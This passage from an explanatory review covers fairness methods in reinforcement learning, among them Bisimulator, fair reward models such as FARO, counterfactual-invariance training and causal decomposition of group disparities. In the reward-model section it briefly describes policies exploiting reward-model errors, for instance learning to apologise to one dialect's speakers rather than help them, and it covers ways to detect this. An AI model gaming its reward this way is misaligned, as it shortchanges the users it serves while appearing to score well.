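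The display changes the bank's decisions more permanently if it hides information, as when some people in group 2 with a displayed score of 4 have a true score of 3 and others have a true score of 4. The bank can't distinguish these applicants by displayed score, but in this simulation it also sees each applicant's past rates of repayment and default, which may help it tell them apart. Hiding information doesn't necessarily help the group, because the bank could respond by rejecting the stronger applicants along with the weaker ones.

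In admissions, the adjustable setting is the price each group pays to raise a test score, and Bisimulator learned to lower it for group 2. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call this a change in the observation dynamics because it leaves an applicant's chance of graduating unchanged. But applicants have limited budgets, so a lower price leaves them with more money and lets some buy higher scores they couldn't afford before. The change therefore affects their future behaviour as well as the college's view of them. The researchers themselves compare the lower price to subsidised education.

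The lower price is environment redesign under the definitions used here, and outside a simulation somebody would have to pay for it. It also affects social burden, one of the measures of success. If the price falls by half and applicants buy the same number of points, the burden falls by half even if the college admits the same people. This probably didn't drive the main result, since the reward-only variant, which leaves prices alone, had a slightly lower burden than the full method.

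### Stability and later tests

Bisimulator changes the reward in response to the policy and the policy in response to the reward, so the process might never converge. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues acknowledge that convergence remains an open problem for reinforcement learning methods based on bisimulation metrics. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* partly addresses this by bounding how much the metric can change when the policy changes. In its analysis, cautious policy updates allow better performance guarantees. PPO also limits the size of its updates, which may help Bisimulator in practice, but the bound doesn't cover a method that changes the reward at the same time.

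Most experience with bisimulation metrics comes from a different use, training neural networks to represent similar situations by similar numbers. Researchers do this for robots and game-playing programs, which often receive images full of irrelevant detail. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied one such method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, and found that it can fail in two ways. If the agent rarely receives a reward, most situations look alike and the network may represent them all by nearly the same numbers. If the model that predicts the next state is inaccurate, the numbers can instead grow without limit.

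They observed the second failure in a pole-balancing task that gives a reward only when the pole is almost upright. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both failures as known weaknesses of the method, along with its assumption that next states follow a normal distribution.

Bisimulator doesn't train a network to represent states, so such runaway growth is less of a concern. Its equivalent of the first failure is a correction that makes all rewards alike. Bisimulator does use the same normal distribution and simplified distance formula, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that these don't meet the conditions of the proofs that a unique metric exists. In lending, a borrower's score moves up or down by one point, so the normal distribution is only a rough approximation. These problems matter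 mainly for the observation step, which is another reason to prefer the reward-only variant.

It is also uncertain how much the metrics contribute to the success of the methods that use them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, using 370 combinations of simulated control task and distracting noise. The method that did best on tasks without images owed much of its success to other components, such as training the network to predict the next state. When the team isolated the metric's effect on the network's ability to filter out noise, they found only a marginal benefit. Doina Precup, who helped introduce bisimulation metrics in 2004, co-wrote both this study and the Bisimulator paper. The result is weak evidence against Bisimulator, because filtering noise from images is a very different problem from fair lending, but it strengthens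 the case for comparing Bisimulator with a simple bonus.

Bisimulator does not seem to have been tested independently. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses the same lending simulation but compares its methods with ordinary PPO and two fairness-aware versions, including A-PPO, rather than with Bisimulator. Valdrighi and colleagues describe Bisimulator without testing it, and object that it and the other methods they review assume that repayment outcomes are available during learning. This objection only partly applies to Bisimulator. In lending, its correction needs the bank's rewards, which the bank observes, and not the outcomes of rejected applicants. In admissions, however, the reward depends on whether rejected applicants would have graduated, which a real college doesn't know.

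Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation that would be a harder test. A repaid loan earns the bank 0.2 and a default costs it 0.8, so the bank loses money on average when it lends to anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. The bank starts with funds of 1,000. Under ordinary PPO, its funds averaged 1,625 over the run, and the recall gap was 0.38. ELBERT-PO nearly matched Bisimulator in the earlier tests, but its recall gap here was 0.30 because it could measure recall only among approved applicants. A version of A-PPO that received everyone's true outcomes reduced the gap to 0.05, but the bank's funds averaged only 1,157. Approving everyone would be an expensive way to equalise recall, so a successful method would have to choose its additional loans carefully.

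## Fair reward models for language models

Bisimulator corrects a reward that a programmer wrote down. Developers of chatbots usually learn the reward itself from data. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability it gives to the answer that people chose, $y_w$, over the rejected one, $y_l$, is

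$$p_w=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The language model is the policy. A prompt is the state, and a whole answer is the action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly this drift is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

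### Group bias in reward models

Some of those errors affect certain groups more than others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, both in mainstream English and in a rule-based translation into African American Language. Accuracy was lower on the translations for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly ranked a refusal first when a prompt asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but ranked the answer that revealed the PIN first when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Speakers of the dialect rated such translations as only moderately natural, so odd phrasing may explain part of the drop.

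*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models by putting short statements of identity in front of answers. One reward model, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, favoured an answer that began "I am a woman." over the same answer with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 9 points when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." Real answers rarely begin this way, but the test shows that irrelevant words about identity can change a ranking.

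A difference in average scores is weaker evidence. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, gave eight reward models abstracts by researchers in eight academic disciplines, and found that every model's scores differed significantly between disciplines. But adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither $p_w$ nor the best policy. Economists could therefore get lower scores than physicists without getting worse answers from the trained language model.

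*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven reward models consistently matched the opinions of some American groups better than those of others. Prompts describing a target group didn't overcome this, so developers can't easily fix such biases with instructions.

### Parity as a condition on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, impose a fairness condition while the reward model trains. Their method, FARO, offers several conditions. Let $S$ be a person's group and $U$ an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age. Demographic parity requires, for all groups $i$ and $j$,

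$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[p_w\mid S=i]-\mathbb{E}[p_w\mid S=j]\bigr|\le\gamma$$

Counterfactual fairness requires the same within each value $k$ of the other attribute:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[p_w\mid S=i,U=k]-\mathbb{E}[p_w\mid S=j,U=k]\bigr|\le\mu$$

This gives "demographic parity" a third meaning, besides decision parity and return parity. Since $p_w$ always refers to the answer that people chose, the condition requires the reward model to predict each group's choices with equal confidence on average. This requirement is closer to equal accuracy than to equal approval rates.

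Suppose $p_w$ averages 80% for young men, 60% for old men, 60% for young women and 80% for old women. With equal numbers in each category, both sexes average 70%, which satisfies demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness. The name "counterfactual fairness" is also misleading, because it normally requires that the same person would get the same treatment as a member of another group, whereas this condition compares averages over different people.

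The training objective is

$$\min_\phi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;-\mathbb{E}[\log p_w]+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $C$ measures how far the gaps exceed their tolerances. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The multipliers $\lambda$ rise while a gap is too large, as in other Lagrangian methods. To save computation, FARO compares each group only with one reference group. Nine groups then need 8 comparisons instead of 36, and if every group is within $\gamma$ of the reference, any two are within $2\gamma$ of each other.

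FARO moves the constraint from the policy to the reward. The reward model's developers still have to collect group labels, choose a tolerance and solve a constrained problem, but other developers can then use the finished model with an ordinary learning algorithm and no group labels. As with other parity constraints, a reward model can also satisfy the constraint by becoming less accurate for the better-served group, although the accuracy term discourages this.

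Choi and colleagues prove that the trained reward model meets its condition up to an error that shrinks with more training and with more data from the smallest group. Their proof relies on convexity, which neural networks generally lack, so measuring the gaps directly is safer for a real reward model.

### Tests on stereotypes and toxicity

Choi and colleagues built reward models from three small language models and trained them on PRISM, a dataset that records the demographics of the people who gave feedback. They used the reward models to answer multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of stereotypes. A typical question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled a bombing, and asks who planted the bomb. If the question is ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't include the answer, the correct choice is that nobody can know. The bias score is zero if wrong answers don't lean towards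 the stereotype. The table shows results for the ambiguous questions.

| Model | Bias: original / parity / counterfactual | Accuracy: original / parity / counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 / 6.81 / 10.55 | 63.9% / 63.2% / 62.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 / 9.15 / 9.01 | 42.1% / 46.6% / 45.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 / 9.11 / 8.04 | 59.0% / 59.2% / 58.9% |

Bias fell in every case, by more than half for Gemma under demographic parity, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a second test, each language model generated ten responses to each prompt, where the prompts mentioned people from many groups, and the reward model picked one. With Gemma, the parity version cut average toxicity to 46% of its level without reranking, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two models, all versions of FARO left toxicity at 91% to 100% of that level.

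These comparisons do not include a reward model trained on PRISM without the fairness condition, so they can't show whether training on people's preferences might reduce stereotyped answers by itself. Choi and colleagues did include an unconstrained baseline when predicting employment from American census data. With the fairness condition, the parity gap fell from 3.7 to 0.7 points without loss of accuracy, but this was ordinary classification. The language tests also don't measure what the fairness condition equalises. FARO equalises how well the reward model predicts the choices of different people who gave feedback, while BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people in its questions.

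Most importantly, the reward model only chose among existing answers in both language tests, so these tests don't show what happens when a language model trains against the reward.

### From a fair reward to a fair policy

For that step, Choi and colleagues offer a theorem. If two language models start from the same model and train with the same $\beta$, one on a FARO reward and one on an ordinary reward, the first should end up at least as fair as the second, apart from a small error. The proof starts from the known formula for the best policy:

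$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A larger difference between the rewards of two answers produces a larger difference between their probabilities. Choi and colleagues infer from this that a smaller reward gap between groups produces a smaller gap in the policy, but this doesn't follow.

Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives them equal probability. For group A, the reward model assigns the preferred answer a probability of 70% on every prompt. For group B, it assigns 95% on half of the prompts and 45% on the rest. Both groups average 70%, so the reward satisfies demographic parity. With $\beta=1$, the policy has the same probabilities as the reward model, so both groups get the preferred answer equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the odds to the tenth power, and group A gets the preferred answer almost 100%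 of the time while group B gets it only 56% of the time.

An unfair reward can do better. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 90% probability on every prompt from group A and 70% on every prompt from group B, its parity gap is 20 points. With $\beta=0.1$, however, the trained policy gives both groups the preferred answer almost every time. The example invalidates the only argument for the theorem, though it doesn't prove that the theorem fails for the particular rewards that training produces. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is not extreme, since Choi and colleagues report the most robust trade-offs for $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1.

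Because the condition averages probabilities, it can hide differences in ranking accuracy between groups. In the first case, the reward model ranks every pair correctly for group A but only half of the pairs for group B, and strong optimisation turns this into a difference in behaviour. A designer could reduce the problem by also checking the reward model's ranking accuracy for each group.

The penalty for drifting limits such changes but also preserves whatever bias the starting model has. Choi and colleagues state that the group gap $\Delta$ in the policy satisfies

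$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

With a divergence of 0.02, the gap could grow by at most 20 points. At 0.5, the limit is 100 points, so it no longer restricts the gap. Long answers easily reach 0.5 because the divergence adds up over tokens (words and parts of words). A 500-token answer reaches it with an average divergence of 0.001 per token.

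The limit can also fail for small groups, because the divergence is an average over all prompts. If a group writes 5% of the prompts and all of the drift happens on those prompts, an overall divergence of 0.02 is a divergence of 0.4 within the group. That is enough to cut the group's chance of a good answer from 50% to 9%, about twice the change that the formula allows.

Optimisation can also lead the policy to produce answers unlike any in the preference data, and nobody has checked whether the reward model scores such answers fairly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If such an error occurred mainly for prompts in one dialect, the policy could learn to apologise to speakers of that dialect instead of helping them. The reward model could still pass a parity test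 on the original preference pairs if few of them contained apologies.

Researchers can detect this kind of exploitation by scoring answers with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments in which the two scores diverged. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites work showing that a penalty based on another measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence, gives guarantees that the KL penalty can't. Those guarantees cover the quality of answers but not the gap between groups.

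### Fairness rewards during training

A developer can instead reward fairness while training the language model itself. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) used other language models' judgements to train a small reward model that scores how biased a text is. They then trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce text that scored as less biased. Average toxicity on one test fell from 0.029 to 0.014, and accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 27.5% to 31.2%. The BBQ gain is weaker evidence because some of the reward model's training sentences came from BBQ. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, BBQ accuracy fell.

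This reward scores each answer separately, so it can't detect when two groups get different answers that each look harmless. It can also favour evasive answers. The trained model responded to a hostile comment about a jihadist in the White House by saying that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare answers across groups directly. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender, and identified 1,737 pairs for which the difference shouldn't affect the answer. Their starting model had 4 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on prompts that don't mention people. It treated the groups almost alike but wasn't very helpful.

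They first trained it in the usual way against a publicly available reward model. In 69% of comparisons, that reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person, and in 74% it scored the answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man. A constant preference like this doesn't affect training, because the algorithm compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers also tended to score relatively well under the prompt they were written for, which rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to race and gender. After training, the language model was more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions differed more between groups, as did the content and tone of its longer answers. BBQ didn't reveal the problem, since the bias score for ambiguous questions fell after training, so FARO's BBQ results are weaker evidence about how a chatbot treats people in conversation.

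Demir and colleagues then tried four ways to encourage equal treatment. The most successful adds a penalty:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's answers to them, and $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he". The first term compares the scores of answers written for a woman with those of answers written for a man, after $\tau$ changes the latter to be about a woman. Both scores in each bracket use the same prompt, so any constant preference cancels.

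This method kept most of the gain in helpfulness and produced the most consistent long answers, as judged by three other language models, although the judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair. All four methods slowed the growth of group differences, but none restored the equal treatment of the starting model. When the training data also included prompts for which race or gender does matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was as large as under ordinary training. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed that gap when training used only prompts for which race and gender are irrelevant, but it also made the model less helpful and its long answers less consistent.

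## Measuring how much disparity comes from the environment

A fairness penalty discourages a gap between groups whatever its cause, but how to remove the gap depends on the cause. Suppose group 2's average credit score is ten points below group 1's. If the bank rejects people in group 2 whom it would approve in group 1, changing the bank's reward can fix that. If the bank treats equal scores equally and group 2 started ten points behind, a period of extra help could close the gap, and equal treatment would then keep it closed. But if a repaid loan raises scores more in group 1 than in group 2, equal treatment widens the gap every year. The designer then has to keep favouring group 2 or change the environment, for instance through subsidies.

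Deng and colleagues developed a way to tell these cases apart. They say an environment has *dynamics fairness* if a person's group does not directly affect the reward or the next state. Two people with the same score who get the same decision then have the same prospects, regardless of group. The groups may still fare differently because of where they start or how the bank treats them.

### Direct and indirect effects

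Deng and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A person's state influences the decision, and both influence the reward and the next state. The person's group can influence all of these, so it can affect the reward both directly and through the person's state and the decision.

The *natural direct effect* is the amount by which group 2's average reward would rise if its members kept their own states and decisions but the environment rewarded them as it rewards group 1. The *natural indirect effect* is the further rise if they also had group 1's states and decisions. The two add up to the whole gap in average reward, and adding up the discounted gaps of all rounds gives the gap in returns:

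$$J_1-J_2=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(\text{direct}_t+\text{indirect}_t)$$

(Deng and colleagues define the indirect effect with the opposite sign and subtract it.)

Nobody can observe people who have group 2's scores and decisions but group 1's rewards. Under assumptions discussed below, however, ordinary records are enough to estimate the direct effect:

$$\text{direct}=\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R\mid g=1,s,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid g=2,s,a]\bigr)\,P(s,a\mid g=2)$$

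The formula compares people from the two groups who have the same state and received the same decision, and weights each comparison by how common that combination is in group 2. Replacing the reward $R$ with the next state gives the direct effect on the next state.

In the following example, the reward is the borrower's average benefit from a loan, and a rejected applicant gets nothing.

| Credit score | Share of group (group 1 / group 2) | Approval rate (group 1 / group 2) | Benefit per loan (group 1 / group 2) |
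|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% / 40% | 100% / 100% | $800 / $600 |
| Low | 20% / 60% | 50% / 25% | $400 / $200 |

The average benefit per applicant is $680 in group 1 and $270 in group 2, a gap of $410. In group 2, 40% of applicants have a high score and get a loan, and another 15% have a low score and get one. Each of these loans would bring $200 more benefit in group 1, so the direct effect is $0.55\times 200=110$ dollars. The other $300 is the indirect effect, which comes from group 2's lower scores and its lower approval rate at low scores.

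The split depends on which group the calculation starts from. In group 1, 90% of applicants get a loan. If group 1 received group 2's benefits, it would lose $200 per loan, or an average of $180 per applicant. The environment's direct share of the gap is 27% when starting from one group and 44% when starting from the other, and both calculations are valid.

The difference can be far larger. Deng and colleagues checked their decomposition on a model in which the chance of a reward follows an S-shaped curve, and the group, the state and the decision each shift a person along it. When these shifts were large, they found the direct effect dominated. At one of their settings, adding the direct effect raises group 2's chance from 50% to 95%, about nine tenths of the gap. But removing it from group 1 lowers that group's chance by less than a quarter of a percentage point, because group 1's state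 and decision already put it at the top of the curve. A designer should compute the effect both ways before attributing a particular percentage of a gap to the environment.

### Unfair transitions that look like history

The direct effect on the reward also misses most of the harm from unequal transitions. Suppose both groups start with a score of 50 and get the same loans, and the reward in each round equals the score. Scores rise by two points per round in group 1 and by one in group 2. After ten rounds the scores are 70 and 60, so the rewards differ by 10. People with equal scores get equal rewards, so the direct effect on the reward is zero and the whole gap counts as indirect, even though the environment caused all of it.

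Deng and colleagues therefore also test the direct effect on the next state, which is one point per round in this example. If either effect differs from zero, the environment violates dynamics fairness. An environment can also violate it when both effects are zero, because it could favour group 1 at high scores and group 2 at low scores, and the differences could cancel in the average. Looking at each score separately would reveal this.

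They also acknowledge that the indirect effect doesn't separate the decision-maker's contribution from the rest. In the lending example, one could split the $300 by replacing group 2's approval rates with group 1's and then doing the same with the scores, which attributes $60 to decisions and $240 to scores. Replacing the scores first attributes $20 to decisions and $280 to scores. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation for a single past action in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In a simulated sepsis case, they attributed 46% of the effect of choosing a different treatment to the later decisions of a doctor and an AI assistant, and 54% to changes in the patient's condition. They didn't study groups, but a designer could adapt the idea by simulating group 2 with group 1's transitions and comparing the returns.

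Any such diagnosis requires a model that has information about each person's group. Some developers remove this information to make predictions fairer. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) removed it from models of how students learn. On three real datasets, the resulting models predicted almost no gap where the data contained one. A tutoring program that offers help to students with low predicted success would then give less help to the group that is behind.

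### Tests in simulation and the InsightFair planner

Deng and colleagues tested the estimation formula on an allocation task from ML-fairness-gym. An agent distributes resources between two sites where incidents such as rat infestations occur, and it loses reward for missed incidents and for the resources it uses. Incidents at a site become less frequent if the agent resolves more than half of them, and more frequent otherwise.

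One set of experiments varied how much the rewards favoured each site, with eight levels per site, giving 64 environments. Another set of 64 varied the transitions instead. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when both sites had the same level, and grew with the difference between the levels. Tests in a lending simulation gave similar results.

These conditions were favourable because the groups had identical starting points and the simulation recorded everything relevant about their states. Estimates from real data will also never be exactly zero, so a designer has to decide how large an effect must be to count as a violation.

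Deng and colleagues then built the diagnosis into a planner called InsightFair. It learns a model of the environment, including how each group responds, and uses the model to predict the results of possible sequences of actions. If the environment seems fair and the groups' states are nearly equal, it considers only plans that treat both groups the same. Otherwise it may treat them differently. In both cases, it ranks plans by

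$$\text{predicted return}-\lambda\times\text{predicted return gap}$$

so the planner still needs a parity penalty and someone to choose its weight. The diagnosis only determines when the planner may treat the groups differently.

The experiments compared InsightFair with PETS, a similar planner that ignores fairness, and with two variants of PETS. Fair-A always treats both groups the same, and Fair-S is designed to equalise their states. In an unfair version of the allocation task, InsightFair earned slightly less than PETS and Fair-A but had a much smaller gap in return between the groups. Fair-S also reduced the gap, but lost more reward because it made the better-off group worse off. In unfair lending, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a comparable return, while Fair-A did worst.

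When the environment was fair but one group started ahead, InsightFair treated the groups the same in most rounds once their states were close, while PETS kept treating them differently. In the lending version, Fair-A's equal treatment let the gap in scores grow, partly by chance.

In the unfair environments, the smaller gap probably comes mainly from the penalty rather than the diagnosis, because the diagnosis leaves the planner free to treat the groups differently there, as PETS already can. A comparison with a planner that has the penalty but no diagnosis would have settled this. The diagnosis has a clearer role in the fair environments, where it stops the planner from treating equally placed groups differently. The published pseudocode has two problems for anyone reimplementing the method. It subtracts the signed gap, which would reward pushing one group ahead of the other, and it contradicts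 itself about which setting marks a fair environment.

### Qualification gain parity

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Jacob Lear and Lu Zhang look at how much people's qualifications improve instead of at the reward. A policy satisfies *qualification gain parity* if the average total improvement over the period is the same in both groups. The result depends heavily on how the designer chooses to measure improvement. In their experiments, they use the change in the cube of the credit score, reasoning that progress is harder at higher levels. On a scale from 1 to 7, a step from 6 to 7 then counts about 18 times as much as a step from 1 to 2, so a group with low scores needs many more steps to achieve the same measured gain.

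They split each group's gain by comparing the real policy with two hypothetical ones. One rejects everybody. In the other, people's scores change as they would under the real policy, but each round's gain is calculated as if the bank had rejected them. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Policy | Gain in group 1 | Gain in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixture | 2 | 0 | 2 |
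| Reject everybody | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The *direct policy effect* is how much the gap changes from the mixture to the real policy, here 1, and reflects the immediate results of loans. The *indirect policy effect* is how much the gap changes from rejecting everybody to the mixture, here 0, and reflects how past loans alter later opportunities. The remaining 2 points are the *spurious policy effect*, the gap that would arise if the bank rejected everybody. No lending policy can change this part, so a bank that wants parity has to offset it with loans that help group 2 more.

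These labels don't cleanly separate the bank's effect from the environment's. If both groups get the same loans but group 2 gains less from each, the difference is counted in the direct policy effect even though the environment causes it. To detect this, a designer would need to compare the groups' gains per loan, much as in Deng and colleagues' test.

Lear and Zhang also consider benefit fairness, which requires that people from different groups who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If the people in both groups would gain equally from loans throughout the process, benefit fairness makes the direct policy effect zero. If one group has more people who would gain a lot, benefit fairness conflicts with the goal of making that effect zero.

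Two versions of PPO were trained in a lending simulation. PPO-C penalizes the squared gap in qualification gains, and PPO-Cb also penalizes violations of benefit fairness. In the simulation, scores could also drift up or down regardless of the bank's decisions. Two settings used repayment probabilities from real loan data and gave group 2 lower initial scores. In the third setting, the groups started equal, but group 2's scores were more likely to drift down.

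PPO-C and PPO-Cb produced smaller gaps in qualification gains than ordinary PPO and two other fairness-aware methods in all three settings. This is unsurprising, since the other methods did not optimise for that measure. PPO-C's profits were fairly competitive, while PPO-Cb's were usually lower. During training, the direct policy effect changed more than the indirect one, which suggests that the penalty worked mainly through the immediate results of loans.

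If both groups gain equally, the initial gap between them remains. Lear and Zhang therefore add an imaginary earlier round in which both groups had the same qualifications, and count the initial gap as a difference in gains since then. With this change, their methods brought the groups' qualifications closer together than the other methods did in the two settings with real loan data.

### Hidden causes and missing comparisons

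Deng and colleagues' formula assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both a person's state or decision and what happens next. Suppose loan officers interview applicants and approve low scorers in group 2 only if they seem unusually promising. The formula then compares especially promising borrowers in group 2 with more ordinary ones in group 1, so it understates group 2's disadvantage. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that causal models with independent random factors, such as the one used here, often can't capture the correct counterfactuals.

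Unrecorded factors also affect what "direct" means. If people in group 1 have richer families than other people with the same credit score, and family money helps them benefit from loans, the formula includes this advantage in the direct effect. The environment does produce unequal outcomes for the groups at equal scores, but the designer might look for discrimination by employers or lenders when the difference comes from family savings.

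The groups also need to overlap, in that the data must include examples from group 1 for every combination of state and decision that occurs in group 2, but not the reverse. If the bank never lent to low scorers in group 1, the data would not show that such loans bring them $400, and a neural network's estimate would be a guess. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2023) states a similar condition for policies that give a disadvantaged group the same treatment as comparable members of an advantaged group. Overlap is likely to be worst where the gap between the groups is largest, because few people in the two groups then have similar scores.

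### What it means to change someone's group

The natural direct effect describes what would happen if group 2's members belonged to group 1 but kept their scores. Deng and colleagues concede that a person's identity generally can't be changed, but argue that the effect can still be estimated reliably under suitable assumptions. Methods that rewrite past records as if applicants belonged to another group have the same problem.

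Many statisticians follow the maxim "no causation without manipulation", which excludes race and sex as causes because no experiment can assign them. A causal diagram treats sex as a trait separate from its effects, and assumes that one could change any of those effects while leaving the others alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, arguing that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. Similarly, if poor access to credit is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in some society, comparing people of different races with the same access removes part of what one meant to measure.

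One reply is that an intervention can be purely theoretical. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that researchers need not distinguish between variables that people can and can't manipulate. Another reply is to change how others perceive a person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the example of randomising the names on job applications in experiments. This works well for studying a bank's decision, but a different name on a loan application doesn't change how employers or neighbours treat the borrower afterwards, so we learn little about the environment.

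Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies that an effect of race is well defined whether a researcher holds everything else equal or lets associated traits vary as they do in society. When he reanalysed a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates if associated traits varied, but not if everything else was equal. Which effect to measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Deng and colleagues' direct effect, which holds scores and decisions equal, suits a designer who wants to know whether equal treatment would be enough, but it isn't the whole effect of race.

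For a designer, the most useful reply may be to replace the group with something that can change. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) discuss the basketball question that had the largest gap between male and female test-takers on the 1987 SAT, an American college admissions test. They ask how a girl would have answered with a typical boy's exposure to sports, rather than how she would have answered as a boy. An experiment could in principle test the effect of that exposure. In lending, the equivalent might be the interest rate that group 2's borrowers pay or their distance from a branch.

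It is also possible to explain an observed gap without treating the group as a cause at all. Yu and Elwert divide a gap in outcomes into four parts, which for loans would be:

- the gap that would exist without any loans;
- the part due to different approval rates;
- the part due to different average effects of a loan;
- the part due to one group's loans going more reliably to the people who benefit most.

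Suppose group 1's average score would be 1 point higher than group 2's without loans. The bank approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, at random within each group, and a loan raises scores by 3 points in group 1 and 2 points in group 2. The gap is then 2 points. Different approval rates account for $2\times(0.6-0.4)=0.4$ points and different loan effects for $0.6\times(3-2)=0.6$. Raising group 2's approval rate to 60% would remove only a fifth of the gap.

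This calculation still assumes that no hidden factor affects both who gets a loan and how scores develop, but it needs no such assumption about group membership. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) makes the same point about a related method, which needs one assumption of this kind where natural effects need two. Deng and colleagues' formula can also be read as purely descriptive, because it compares the recorded outcomes of people with the same scores and decisions. A designer can then use it to show that equal treatment leaves group 2 behind, whatever one thinks about race as a cause. To predict how a subsidy or training programme would change this, the designer needs evidence about that programme's effects.

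## Changing the environment through subsidies, support and capacity

Subsidies and training programmes change the transition dynamics, and a simple model shows why this can do more than a single round of help. Each group consists of people who are qualified, for instance able to repay a loan, and people who aren't. In each period, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability $a$, and a qualified person loses that status with probability $b$. If $q_t$ is the qualified share in period $t$, then

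$$q_{t+1}=q_t+a(1-q_t)-b\,q_t$$

The qualified share $q$ stops changing when gains equal losses, at $q=a/(a+b)$. If $b$ is 0.1 in both groups, but $a$ is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2, then 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 are qualified in the long run.

A one-off programme might raise group 2's share to 75%. The group then loses a fifth of its remaining gain in each period, because its distance from the long-run level shrinks by the fraction $a+b$. Its share falls to 70% after one period, 58% after five and 53% after ten. Raising group 2's $a$ to 0.3 instead closes the gap permanently if $a$ stays at that level. The share climbs from 50% to 60% in one period and to 73% in five. A designer could also cut $b$ to a third of its value, for instance by helping qualified people through illness or unemployment. The share then approaches the same 75% more slowly, reaching 63% after five periods.

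### When the same constraint helps or harms

In lending, $a$ and $b$ may depend on whom the bank approves. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, distinguish two effects of approval. A loan may give people resources that help them become or stay qualified (the "leg-up" effect), or people who already have approval may see less reason to make an effort (the "lack of motivation" effect). In their model, the bank sees a score, not the qualification itself, and maximises its profit in each round without considering later rounds.

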